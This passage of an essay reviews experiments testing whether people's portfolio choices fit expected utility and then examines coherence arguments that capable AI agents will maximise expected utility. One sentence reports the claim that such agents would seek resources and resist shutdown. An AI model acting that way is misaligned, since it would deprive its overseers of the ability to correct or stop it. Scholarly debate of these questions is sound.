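The students' distribution of minimal e did not differ detectably from the panel's. This makes weak incentives an unlikely explanation for the failures, since the students had real money at stake on a randomly chosen question and still failed. Students who were far from SEU with the stock also tended to be far from it with the bag, so the failures were not specific to one task. The rank correlation was 0.41 among those who saw the volatile chart and 0.58 among the rest. Students were somewhat closer to SEU with the bag, but they always did the stock rounds first, so practice may explain the improvement.

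We can't tell from either measure how much money a subject would lose to someone who set out to exploit them. In their summary for the pensions institute, Echenique and colleagues list protection against "money pumps" among the reasons for advising people to follow SEU. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the person, that leaves them with a sure loss. But the experiment had subjects divide up budgets and never offered them such a series.

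### Did people respond to prices and odds?

Echenique and colleagues checked for downward-sloping demand by calculating, for each subject, the correlation between the relative price of the two assets and the relative amounts bought. The correlation was negative, as the theory predicts, for 92.1% of students in one task and 88.2% in the other. The panel's purchases also moved in the predicted direction on average.

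The authors interpret the results to mean that people respond to prices in the right direction but not enough to satisfy SEU. The second part, that the response is too weak for SEU, is well supported. A single pair of rounds like the Monday and Tuesday purchases is enough to fail the exact test, and the other 18 rounds could easily keep the overall correlation negative.

The first half is less impressive than the percentages suggest, because someone who ignored the token values and divided their tokens at random would still tend to end up with more dollars in the account where each token was worth more. This alone pushes the correlation below zero, so a negative correlation is only weak evidence that a subject paid attention to prices.

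How strongly subjects responded to prices helps explain their scores. Subjects whose purchases barely changed with prices tended to have a high minimal e, especially if they kept their payoffs nearly equal. Many of them had a CCEI at or close to 1, because always buying about the same amount of each asset is a consistent way to choose. These subjects account for part of the gap between the GARP results and the SEU results.

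Echenique and colleagues also checked whether subjects understood the events they were betting on. In rounds five and six, a token was worth 32 cents in the first account and 28 cents in the second. In round five the first account paid only if the stock rose sharply, but in round six it paid unless the stock fell sharply. The second event includes the first, so subjects who understood the question should have put at least as many tokens in the first account in round six as in round five. More than 70% of students met this condition, and 90% did within a margin of five tokens. In the panel, about 60% met it exactly and 78% within the margin.

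The other 22% of the panel cut their bet by more than five tokens when the event became more likely. These people were also further from SEU on average, so some of the panel's failures probably reflect inattention or confusion. But confusion can't be the main explanation for the students, because nine in ten passed the looser check and none passed the SEU test with the stock.

### Was ambiguity aversion the cause?

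MEU, which allows for a dislike of unknown odds, fitted only one more person than SEU did, a member of the panel. It also came barely closer to fitting the panel as a whole, with an average minimal e of 1.60, compared with 1.61 for SEU. Since Ellsberg, economists have usually attributed violations of SEU to a dislike of unknown odds, but if that were the explanation here, MEU should have fitted many of the people whom SEU did not.

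Echenique and colleagues infer that their subjects' beliefs may have varied with their choices, but not in the pessimistic way that MEU requires. They allow that another theory of ambiguity aversion might do better, and say they tested MEU because it was the only such theory with a test of this kind. Dembo and colleagues, using a different test, found that people's choices were as consistent with expected utility with unknown odds as with known odds, which also suggests that unknown odds are not the main problem.

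The subjects also answered a version of Ellsberg's question. Bag A held ten orange chips and ten green ones, and bag B held 20 chips in an unknown mixture of the two colours. Subjects picked a winning colour and then chose which bag to bet on. Because they picked the colour, they had no reason to fear that someone had filled bag B to make them lose. They bet three times: once with a slightly larger prize for bag A, once with equal prizes, and once with a slightly larger prize for bag B. For students, the prize was $10, and the larger prize was 50 cents more. The panel's amounts were again ten times as large.

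Someone who bets on bag A all three times gives up a bonus to avoid the unknown odds. In the laboratory, 44% of students did this, compared with 26% of the panel. Counting everyone who chose bag A in the first two questions raises the figures to 68.5% and 44%. The panel's answers may be noisy, since about 30% of its members turned down bag A even when it paid $5 more, either because they liked the unknown odds or because they weren't reading carefully.

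These answers poorly predicted how people divided their tokens. Subjects close to SEU in the market rounds were not reliably less ambiguity averse in the Ellsberg question. In the panel, people further from SEU were, if anything, less likely to show ambiguity aversion. Many subjects disliked unknown odds when comparing them directly with known ones, but this dislike does not explain why nearly everyone failed the SEU test.

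### Who came closest to SEU?

If capable agents tend towards expected utility, we might expect people who reason better to be closer to SEU than others. The experiment found only weak evidence of this. Students took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Those who solved all three had a lower minimal e than those who solved none, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two market tasks. In the panel, the relation between test scores and minimal e was weak and not statistically significant.

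Financial literacy predicted closeness to SEU somewhat better. Echenique and colleagues had two measures of it from earlier surveys of the panel. People who scored above the median on one measure were closer to SEU, but there was no such link for the other. Knowing about investments may make people choose more coherently, or it may only make this task more familiar to them.

Age made no detectable difference to how close people were to SEU, although the panel included both people in their twenties and retirees. Education had no consistent effect. People with an associate or professional degree were closer to SEU than those who had stopped at high school, but people with a full college degree were not. Middle and upper-middle earners were further from SEU than those with the lowest incomes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people must satisfy the theory to succeed in life. In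 the 2019 draft, age, education, income, gender, employment and the volatility of the chart together accounted for only 7% of the variation in distance from SEU.

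## Do other human studies agree, and what does a failed test show about a person?

In other budget experiments like this one, hardly anyone's choices fit expected utility exactly either. People also fail when they know the odds, so hiding the odds is not the reason. Results conflict on whether ambiguity aversion explains any of the gap between people's choices and expected utility.

### People fail with known odds too

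In *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, Echenique and colleagues reanalysed three online experiments, with 1,182 people from a Dutch panel and 1,119 and 1,423 from two American panels. Each person divided 25 budgets between two accounts, knowing that each account had a 50% chance of being the one that paid. Because the probabilities were given, a person passed if some concave utility function explained their choices. Five of the 3,724 people passed.

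The average minimal e, where higher is worse, was 3.0 in the Dutch panel and 2.5 in each American panel. These figures aren't comparable with the 1.6 for the panel that bet on the stock, because the highest possible e depends on the prices, and because when the odds are known the researcher can't pick the probabilities that best fit a person's choices.

In one American panel, where everyone faced the same 25 budgets, 172 people had a minimal e of 3.59 because of their choice on a single budget. They bought more of one asset even though it cost 4.6 times as much as the other.

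When both accounts are equally likely to pay, someone who buys more of the pricier asset could swap the quantities and get the same chances of the same payoffs for less money. Economists call such a purchase a stochastically dominated choice. Echenique and colleagues found that dominated choices were not uncommon, even among people with a CCEI of 1. These choices can satisfy GARP because someone might prefer the left-hand account, and a utility function can include that preference.

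Reasoning ability was more clearly linked to expected utility here than among the Irvine students and the stock-betting panel. People who solved at least two of the three puzzles in the Cognitive Reflection Test had a lower minimal e than those who solved fewer. So did people who were faster at a self-control task in which they say how many digits a number such as 888 has. Younger people were closer to expected utility than the over-65s in all three panels, and people with jobs were closer than people without. These are differences between group averages, and even the better groups were far from passing.

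### A harder test with three assets

Dembo and colleagues analysed the choices of 154 people in an experiment that David Ahn and colleagues published in 2014. Each person divided each of 50 budgets among the three assets in the shopping version of Ellsberg's urn. Only one asset had a known chance of paying out (one third).

Only 20 people (13%) satisfied GARP exactly, compared with 58% of the Irvine students in the stock task, mostly because the test was harder. Fifty choices among three assets give far more chances for a conflict than two sets of ten choices between two assets. The median CCEI was still 0.96. Nobody's choices fitted probabilistic sophistication or expected utility exactly.

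The budget-shrinking scores, in which 0.9 means a fit once every budget is 10% smaller, are more informative than these pass rates.

| Hypothesis | Score above 0.85 | Above 0.9 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 53.9% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| One-parameter ambiguity model | 70.8% | 39.6% | 15.6% |
| Probabilistic sophistication | 66.2% | 44.8% | 22.1% |
| Multiple-prior class | 83.1% | 68.2% | 38.3% |

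The multiple-prior class contains every well-behaved utility function that treats the two uncertain states alike and respects the known odds. For example, someone in this class must prefer a portfolio that pays $10 in both uncertain states and $5 in the other state to one that pays $5 in both uncertain states and $10 in the other, because the first pays $10 with probability two thirds. MEU belongs to the class if its set of candidate probabilities treats the two uncertain states alike. The class also includes models of people who like unknown odds.

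The one-parameter model is much more specific. It values a portfolio at

(2/3) × α × u(lower uncertain payoff) + (1/3) × u(payoff with known odds) + (2/3) × (1 − α) × u(higher uncertain payoff).

When α is 1/2, this is expected utility with three equally likely states. A higher α gives more weight to the worse of the two uncertain payoffs, which makes the person ambiguity averse. For most people the best-fitting α was close to 1/2, and the median was slightly above it.

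In a companion study, *Ever since Allais*, 168 people did the same task but knew that all three states were equally likely. Dembo and colleagues report that the two groups' scores were distributed similarly, whether they measured consistency with some utility function, with probabilistic sophistication or with expected utility. With known odds, most of the shrinking of people's budgets was needed to remove inconsistent and dominated choices. Making the choices fit expected utility took only about a fifth more shrinking, so preferences like those in Allais's paradox can explain little of the departure from expected utility.

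The pattern is different when the odds are unknown. For 80 of the 154 people, moving from the multiple-prior class to expected utility worsened the fit more than reaching the multiple-prior class did, and for the other 74 it worsened the fit less.

### Why ambiguity models did better here

Among the Irvine students and the stock-betting panel, MEU explained only one person whom SEU did not, and it barely reduced the average distance. Echenique and colleagues point to a similar result in data from an experiment that John Hey and Noemi Pace published in 2014. People made 76 allocations between bets on coloured balls in a bingo blower, a machine that keeps the balls moving. Some questions set one colour against another, and others set one colour against the remaining two. Christopher Chambers, Echenique and Saito later ran the same kind of test on these data, and again MEU did not account for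 the violations of SEU.

The results differ from those of Dembo and colleagues partly because the studies measure errors differently. If Dembo and colleagues had reported only exact pass rates, they too would have found almost no room for ambiguity models, because just one of their 154 subjects fitted even the multiple-prior class exactly. They found room for these models only in their scores, which penalise a choice by how much of the budget is at stake. Minimal e does not account for the stake, so tiny errors can count as much as large ones.

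They also tested a much broader hypothesis about ambiguity. The 68.2% of people with scores above 0.9 is an upper limit for any model in the multiple-prior class, and no single model has reached it. The fairer comparison with MEU is the one-parameter model, which raises the share above 0.9 from 28.6% to 39.6%. When α is above 1/2, this model is a form of MEU. For example, an α of 0.55 gives the same choices as MEU with a probability for each uncertain state anywhere between 0.30 and 0.37. So the two studies don't conflict over whether MEU can describe people at all, because a mild version of it improves the fit for some people in the three-asset data.

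The third asset probably matters as well, because it lets people avoid ambiguity without avoiding risk. One of the 154 people nearly always bought about equal amounts of the two uncertain assets but a different amount of the asset with known odds. Extreme risk aversion can't explain this, because it would have led to equal amounts of all three. This person scored 0.94 for having some utility function, 0.93 for the multiple-prior class, 0.85 for the one-parameter model and only 0.66 for expected utility. The Irvine students had no asset with known odds in their market tasks, so they would have equalised the two payoffs whether they wanted to avoid ambiguity or only risk.

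A looser hypothesis always fits at least as well as a stricter one, so some of the multiple-prior class's advantage must come from its extra freedom. To find out how much, Dembo and colleagues simulated people who chose at random but were as close to probabilistic sophistication as the real subjects. Allowing multiple priors improved the real subjects' scores more than the simulated ones', which suggests that the real choices had a pattern that multiple priors help describe.

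Dembo and colleagues take the pattern to be genuine ambiguity aversion, but someone who treats the two unlabelled assets alike just to keep the task simple would produce it too. One way to check would be to fit the multiple-prior class to the 168 people who knew the odds. Those people had no ambiguity to avoid, so any similar improvement among them would need another explanation. The researchers treat this score as having no counterpart when the odds are known, and don't report one. The check would be worth making because the two groups looked so alike on every score they did compare.

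Even when the odds are unknown, no single model describes everyone. Of 154 people, the one-parameter model fitted 66 better, probabilistic sophistication fitted 69 better, and the two models tied for 19. Using the better model for each person improved on expected utility by more than 0.025 for just over half of the 154.

### Choosing from short menus

People do much better when they choose from short menus of lotteries. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) asked 308 people in St Andrews and Bonn to choose from 15 menus of two to four lotteries. Each menu came up five times, so each person faced 75 decisions. The lotteries had known odds and prizes of up to 24 pounds or euros, and one randomly chosen decision counted for payment. People could also put off a choice, for a fee of 0.50 if that decision counted.

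When someone chose different lotteries from the same menu on different occasions, Dohmen and Gerasimou treated the person as indifferent between those lotteries instead of automatically counting the change as a mistake. They then checked whether this indifference fitted the person's other choices. By this standard, 80 people (26%) maximised a utility function perfectly across all 75 decisions, and 53 of them (about two thirds) also fitted expected utility perfectly.

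To fit expected utility, people had to meet three further conditions. They had to avoid dominated lotteries, and they had to be consistent in preferring safer or riskier lotteries with the same average prize. They also had to satisfy independence, the version of the sure-thing principle for known odds. One pair of menus tested this. The first menu offered a choice between these two lotteries:

| Lottery | Chance of nothing | Middle prize | Top prize |
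|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 25% | 30% chance of 10 | 45% chance of 20 |
| B2 | 25% | 40% chance of 9 | 35% chance of 24 |

The second menu offered a choice between a 50% chance of playing B1 and a 50% chance of playing B2, each giving nothing otherwise. An expected-utility maximiser who prefers B1 in the first menu must prefer the chance of B1 in the second.

The menu test is much easier than the budget experiments. Someone who has a consistent ranking, avoids dominated lotteries and always prefers the safer option can fail only on independence, and would satisfy that half the time by guessing. A budget offers a continuous range of portfolios, so small differences in the amounts people buy can produce a violation. The two-thirds pass rate from the menus is therefore not directly comparable with the near-zero rates from the budgets, although the people who were perfectly consistent over 75 decisions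 were certainly not choosing at random.

The menus also led to fewer dominated choices. Only 8% of people ever chose a dominated lottery when the menu held just that lottery and a better one, and nobody did so every time. Dohmen and Gerasimou suspect that dominated choices are so much more common with budgets because of how experimenters present the decision. When two lotteries are otherwise nearly identical, people can easily see that a 20% chance of nothing is worse than a 10% chance. With a budget, they have to work out for themselves that they could have swapped the quantities and saved money.

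### Mistake, habit or preference?

Failing an exact test shows only that no expected-utility maximiser would have made that whole set of choices. The fault could lie in one choice or many. The person may have made mistakes, misread the prices, changed their mind about the odds, followed a simple rule or wanted something that expected utility doesn't allow.

We can largely rule out non-concave utility. Dembo and colleagues allowed any utility function that increases with money, and still nobody passed. In the three known-odds panels, only 2% of people put everything into one account in more than half of their choices, as risk-seekers would.

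Mistakes clearly matter, because people make fewer of them with practice. Dohmen and Gerasimou gave no feedback, yet people improved from the first time they saw the 15 menus to the last:

| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise some utility function | 34% | 57.5% |
| Maximise expected utility | 24% | 40% |
| Reverse a preference between two lotteries | 60% | 31.5% |
| Violate independence | 32% | 25% |
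| Median time per decision | 16 seconds | 6 seconds |

(The first two rows count only people with a strict ranking, because each menu appeared once per round.)

When a person's first and last choices from a two-lottery menu differed, the experimenters also asked which lottery they now preferred, without reminding them which they had chosen first or last. People preferred their last choice in 71% of cases and their first in 25.5%. It seems that many people were working out what they wanted as they went along, so their early inconsistencies reveal little about their settled preferences. Those who became consistent scored somewhat higher on a reasoning test than those who never did (63% against 58%).

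But random slips can't explain everything. Dembo and colleagues repeatedly drew half of each person's 50 choices and recalculated the scores. For 140 of the 154 people, this reliably showed which was larger, the gap between their choices and the multiple-prior class or the gap between that class and expected utility. People therefore depart from expected utility in their own characteristic ways, at least within one session. A one-day experiment can't show whether these patterns would last until the following week.

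Misread prices are harder to rule out. Echenique and colleagues applied their statistical threshold for minimal e to the three panels with known odds. They allowed only misreadings small enough that a statistical test for telling the true spread of prices from the misread spread would often give the wrong answer. Even with the smallest misreadings they considered, they could reject expected utility for at most 30% of people in the Dutch panel and 11% and 21% in the American ones.

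They conclude that misread prices could account for most people's failures. This is much weaker than claiming that most people maximise expected utility, because a test that allows for large enough errors will reject almost nobody. Minimal e also doesn't show that the errors were in prices, since varying beliefs or utilities instead would give the same score.

If shifting beliefs were the main problem, people who know the odds should come much closer to expected utility. Telling them the odds made no detectable difference in the three-asset task, and only five of the 3,724 people in the panels passed. Some people may ignore the odds they are given, but uncertainty about the odds can't be the main reason they fail.

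Another difficulty is that some rules of thumb fit expected utility very well. In the three-asset experiment, one person almost always put everything into the cheapest asset, as a risk-neutral agent would, and scored 0.994 for expected utility. Another spent the same amount on each asset and scored 0.991. That rule would also have passed the Irvine test.

A third person bought nearly equal amounts of every asset, as an extremely risk-averse agent would, and scored 0.965. The same rule can score much worse on minimal e. Echenique and colleagues show the choices of someone in one of the American panels who kept the two payoffs nearly equal. This person had a perfect score for expected utility when the researchers measured distance by shrinking budgets, but a large minimal e, as in Andrews's example. Whether we call this person close to expected utility therefore depends on the measure.

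To show that a person's settled preferences conflict with expected utility, we would want consistent choices that violate the theory and stay the same when repeated. The person who kept the two uncertain payoffs equal comes close, and so do the theorists who stood by their choices when Ellsberg pointed out the conflict. The three-asset experiment didn't repeat budgets or ask people to reconsider, so we can't tell whether their choices reflect a considered dislike of unknown odds or a habit.

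The menu experiment did repeat its questions, and when the odds were known it found very few people with settled preferences that conflict with expected utility. Of the 80 perfect utility maximisers, 34 never chose two different lotteries from the same menu, and 32 of those 34 fitted expected utility. Of the 46 who did switch, only 21 fitted it. Some of the other 25 may also have had such preferences, but a single mistake on one of the independence menus would have produced the same result.

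## Why would capable AI agents be expected to maximise expected utility?

People who expect capable AI agents to maximise expected utility rarely base this on records of anyone's choices. They argue that any other agent would sometimes lose out by its own standards, and that a capable agent would not put up with such losses. EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), sets the argument out in three steps. (EJT is the forum name of the philosopher Elliott Thornley.)

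1. An agent that is not representable as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as expected-utility maximisers.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The conclusion is only that the agent's choices can be represented as maximising expected utility, so it could be true of an agent that never calculates a utility, like the insurance clerk with the printed table. Authors who use the argument often add that such agents would probably seek resources and resist being shut down, which is why the argument matters to people who worry about dangerous AI.

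### Where the argument came from

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in two papers on self-improving machines, from 2007 and 2008. In a passage that EJT reprints, he writes that a system can always represent its preferences by an expected utility unless it has "vulnerabilities" which "cause it to lose resources without benefit". In his example, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. A machine that could rewrite its own program would have a reason to remove such a flaw.

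Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. In one of his examples, which does not rely on circular preferences, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, three fewer apples than she started with. She gave up 4 apples for each orange she bought, but got only 2 or 3 apples for each one she sold. If she had valued an orange at any fixed number of apples, she could not have wanted to make all three trades.

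He makes a similar argument about probabilities. Suppose an agent gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. Someone offers it 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. The agent values this offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it accepts, and loses 0.2 apples whichever way the coin lands. To avoid such trades, the chances it gives to heads and tails must not add up to more than 100%.

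Yudkowsky describes results like these as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". He says that his own demonstrations are not proofs, and that the real argument, as far as he understands it, is a theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald. He also accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. On Arbital, he concludes that expected utility is the obvious "interim answer" to how an advanced machine would look to people who could not see it running in circles. His position is much more cautious than the three-step argument.

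### What the theorems assume

The best-known theorem is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and concerns lotteries with known odds. An agent can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Two of these, completeness (the agent can compare any two options) and transitivity, are also the conditions for having any utility function over a finite set of options. Independence is the known-odds version of the sure-thing principle. Continuity requires that if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between them.

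These axioms are about the structure of the agent's preferences, and the theorem doesn't involve trades or losses. EJT reviews the other results that people have called coherence theorems and finds that none of them establishes the first step of the argument either.

| Result | What it shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Savage; Bolker and Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit some probabilities and utilities | Any mention of losses |
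| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Losses and preferences |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss exactly when its degrees of belief break the rules of probability | Any limit on preferences |
| Wald's complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

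Wald's theorem comes closest to what the argument needs. Suppose the only uncertainty is the weather, and each policy has one utility if it rains and another if it stays dry. A bet on rain is (3, 0), a bet on dry weather is (0, 3), and a safe option is (1, 1). Neither bet dominates the safe option. But whatever the chance of rain, one of the bets has an expected utility of at least 1.5, so the safe option never maximises expected utility. The theorem avoids this problem by allowing mixtures, in which the agent picks a policy at random. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the bets, its expected utility is 1.5 in either kind of weather, which dominates the safe option. When the agent can choose any mixture, every undominated policy maximises expected utility for some probabilities.

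This reasoning assumes that each policy has a utility in each state. An agent with incomplete preferences has no single utility function that assigns these utilities, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Philosophers have defended the axioms with money-pump arguments, which describe trades that would leave an agent worse off if it broke one of them. The most thorough set is in Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). The argument for continuity shows only that some agents would pay a fixed price to avoid a risk, however tiny the risk became, which is not a sure loss. EJT points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. If no money pump works against incomplete preferences, those three arguments rest on an unsupported assumption.

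### An agent that turns down what it would regret

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways, and completeness allows only one of them, indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Completeness rules out the other attitude, which EJT calls a preferential gap. For example, someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Completeness can sound trivial because an agent with either attitude still has to do something when given two options.

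No utility function can represent the preferences of someone with this gap. The album would need the same utility as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar, but the person prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone.

The standard money pump against such an agent has two steps. The agent starts with the egg and can swap it for the album. If it does, it can then pay a dollar to swap the album back for the egg.

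| First choice | Second choice | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the egg | None | Egg |
| Take the album | Keep the album | Album |
| Take the album | Take the egg minus a dollar | Egg minus a dollar |

Only the last row is dominated, since the agent could have kept the egg and the dollar. The agent finds each swap acceptable on its own, so it might make both. EJT proposes that it avoid this by following a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, the agent will then refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album.

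The policy doesn't leave the agent worse off by its own standards, because the agent didn't prefer the cheaper egg to the album. EJT proves that the same is true of any agent that has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming and can reason backwards from them. Suppose the policy forbade one option because it was worse than the egg, and so forced the agent to take something even worse. Then everything on offer at that point would be worse than the egg, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept the egg.

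A commenter found a case where the policy goes wrong. An agent turns down a sure prize for a better gamble, and the gamble pays almost nothing. Someone then offers the agent the sure prize minus a dollar. The policy requires the agent to refuse because it once turned down the full prize, so it is left with almost nothing. EJT accepted the point and limited the policy to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since it turned the option down.

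Incomplete preferences do not have to lead to dominated strategies, so the first step of the argument is false as stated. Anyone could have found this error by reading the theorems.

### Replies to the objection

Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, replied that the theorems are plainly relevant to coherence and that few people had claimed they prove anything about every advanced AI. He also found completeness reasonable, and asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system without it. Another commenter on EJT's post suggested that complete preferences might require too much computation, or that a system might learn incomplete values from people, or do nothing whenever a situation is unlike its training. All three seem plausible for learned agents. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, say that incomplete preferences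 are ubiquitous in ordinary life, so a system trained on what people write could easily acquire them.

Yudkowsky replied that he would swap the two incomparable goods "in whatever direction is most useful for completing money-pump cycles", and that the agent would have no reason to object. But the agent in the table does object, by refusing the last swap. He also compared EJT's case to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. But the agent with the egg wants many things and merely has no preference between some of them. It can also be as powerful as we like.

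A better reply is that the agent ends up acting as if its preferences were complete. It remembers what it turned down and acts accordingly, so after enough choices an observer may be unable to tell it from an agent that started with a full ranking. EJT agrees that this would happen after a wide enough variety of decisions, but adds that, depending on the details, it might take a very long time or never happen. If the agent has chosen the egg over the album, for example, it must then treat the egg as better than a slightly damaged album, but it can still choose either way between the egg and the album itself.

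*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) makes a different case for completeness. Wentworth had once defended an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, anchovy or mushroom, because it is never willing to trade one for the other. He now thinks that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy. EJT had already noticed a problem with this agent, which trades only for things it strictly prefers. If it holds an egg and can swap it for an album, then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar, it will refuse the first swap and never get the dollar.

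Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) offers another way to handle a gap besides refusing to trade. The agent compares whole plans instead of single swaps, and picks any plan that no other available plan beats. In the example with the extra dollar, it would rule out keeping the egg, because swapping twice is better. It could aim for either the album or the egg plus a dollar. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty.

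Petersen also finds that the rule does not gradually complete the agent's preferences if no new options turn up. If the agent discovers new options, some gaps may close, but there is a permanent limit on how many. Wentworth objected that the agent completes its preferences at the start, when it settles on a plan, and from then on acts like any other maximiser. Petersen compares the agent to a mule between hay and water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water.

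For someone testing behaviour, both are partly right. Choices made under one plan may fit a single utility function. If the tester restarts the agent and it picks another plan, the choices from the two sessions may not fit any single utility function. The agent would then look as if it chose a utility function at random for each session.

The defence of incomplete preferences depends heavily on the agent foreseeing its future trades. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. If it doesn't know what trades are coming, it might choose C over A, then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. An agent that foresaw these trades would choose A at the start. EJT admits to being less convinced than before that we should assume advanced AI agents know their future trades, and accepts that we may therefore have some reason to expect transitive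 preferences.

Philosophers also disagree about whether rationality requires completeness. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, presents a puzzle about choice under uncertainty for people with incomplete preferences and asks whether it shows that they are irrational. But resolving this disagreement would not tell us what AI agents will do. Gustafsson's argument for completeness assumes that the rational choice at any point depends only on what the agent can still get. To predict from this argument that advanced agents will have complete preferences, we would have to assume that they actually ignore the options they have turned down, whereas an agent that follows EJT's policy takes those options into account.

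### Would a capable agent really avoid such losses?

Even if every violation of expected utility exposed an agent to some dominated strategy, the agent might never meet a situation in which it loses. The argument therefore needs a reason to expect advanced agents to be free of violations. Yudkowsky gives a limited one in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. He expects strong and general optimisation to remove violations that are easy enough for people to predict, when a better alternative takes little computation to find. The agent might still commit other violations, but people would be unable to name them in advance.

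*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) treats the argument as describing an incentive to become more coherent. This incentive can work in three ways: the agent may reform itself, the people or processes that produce it may favour more coherent versions, or coherent agents may outcompete others. Grace's example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than they originally got for $5. If the assistant cares about the user's money and can notice the waste, it has a reason to change, and its makers have a reason to change it.

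According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), the agent will reform itself only if it can detect the flaw, the realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the flaw a priority, the prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent, and it can change its own preferences. The pressure to reform may be so weak "as to be often irrelevant".

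Self-reform can also lead to outcomes that the agent currently considers worse. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It could break the cycle by building a successor that prefers A to C. But the successor would pay to exchange C for A, which the original agent regards as paying to be worse off. The original agent may reasonably prefer to keep its cyclic preferences and avoid people who offer trades that exploit them.

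Training is a more reliable route to coherence for today's learned agents, since it doesn't need the agent's consent. But it mostly corrects mistakes that lower the agent's score on its training tasks. Suppose a flaw costs $100 in a sequence of offers that comes up once in ten million tasks, or a thousandth of a cent per task on average. A change that saves one cent on every task is worth a thousand times as much, so we should expect training to make that change first and perhaps never fix the flaw. Full coherence may also require too much computation, because weighing every fine-grained possibility quickly becomes infeasible.

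Company boards show that competition can leave such flaws in place for a long time. Suppose one director ranks three projects X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third Z, X, Y. By majority vote the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. In principle, someone could charge the board a fee each time it switches to a project it prefers, until it is back at the project it started with. Yet companies under fierce commercial pressure still decide by majority vote, presumably because this rarely happens and voting has other advantages. People who want a company's money have easier ways to get it, such as using what they know about a deal that the board doesn't.

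Grace makes a similar point about people, who still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. She warns against reading too much into this, since computers have quickly achieved things that took evolution and culture far longer. An AI system is also easier to attack than a board. If millions of people use identical copies, anyone who finds a profitable sequence of offers can repeat it, and a flaw that was rare in training becomes common in use. The system's makers would then have a strong reason to fix the flaw. So training and competition probably remove losses that are common, large and easy to notice, but we have little reason to think they remove the rest.

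### What the argument predicts for a budget test

For an experiment like the one in Irvine, the argument supports a much stronger prediction about GARP than about expected utility. The earlier agent could have bought its two portfolios for 13 tokens instead of 20 by swapping them between rounds. If both rounds are equally likely to determine its payoff, the swap would have given it the same chance of each portfolio, with 7 tokens left over to buy more. In a longer cycle, the agent can also save tokens by buying the next portfolio in the cycle each round, which never costs more than it actually spent and at least once costs less.

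Every violation of GARP is therefore a dominated strategy over the whole experiment, for any agent that wants more money and doesn't care which round counts. This gives completeness some practical value, because an agent with a full ranking of portfolios passes GARP without planning ahead. An agent with gaps in its ranking could fall into a cycle, since it sees one budget at a time and can't compare plans for rounds it doesn't know about.

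No such swap is available against the agent that bought (4, 1) on Monday and (3, 5) on Tuesday, because it could not have afforded Tuesday's portfolio on Monday. The agent violates SEU, but its ranking of portfolios may still be complete and transitive. To predict that capable agents will not choose this way, we need a separate argument that such a ranking leads to losses, and a reason to think training would have exposed those losses. The prediction also assumes that the agent cares about the money in the test, which is far from obvious for a system trained to write code.

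If Grace is right about the pressure, violations should disappear in a particular order as systems become more capable. Buying more of the more expensive of two assets that are equally likely to pay out should go first, because it wastes money in a single round and is easy to spot. Cycles that violate GARP should go next. Conflicts with SEU that show up only across many rounds should last longest, and may never disappear. A system that almost never made dominated purchases but still failed the SEU test would be hard to reconcile with the unqualified three-step argument, but it is roughly what we should expect from the weaker version.

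## Can someone who maximises a utility function but violates expected utility be exploited?

Someone who maximises a utility function but violates expected utility can be exploited, though a simple series of swaps isn't enough. The exploiter has to offer a sequence of choices, with some of the uncertainty resolving between them, and the agent has to handle such sequences in particular ways. An agent whose choices form a cycle is much easier to exploit.

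### Pumping an agent whose choices form a cycle

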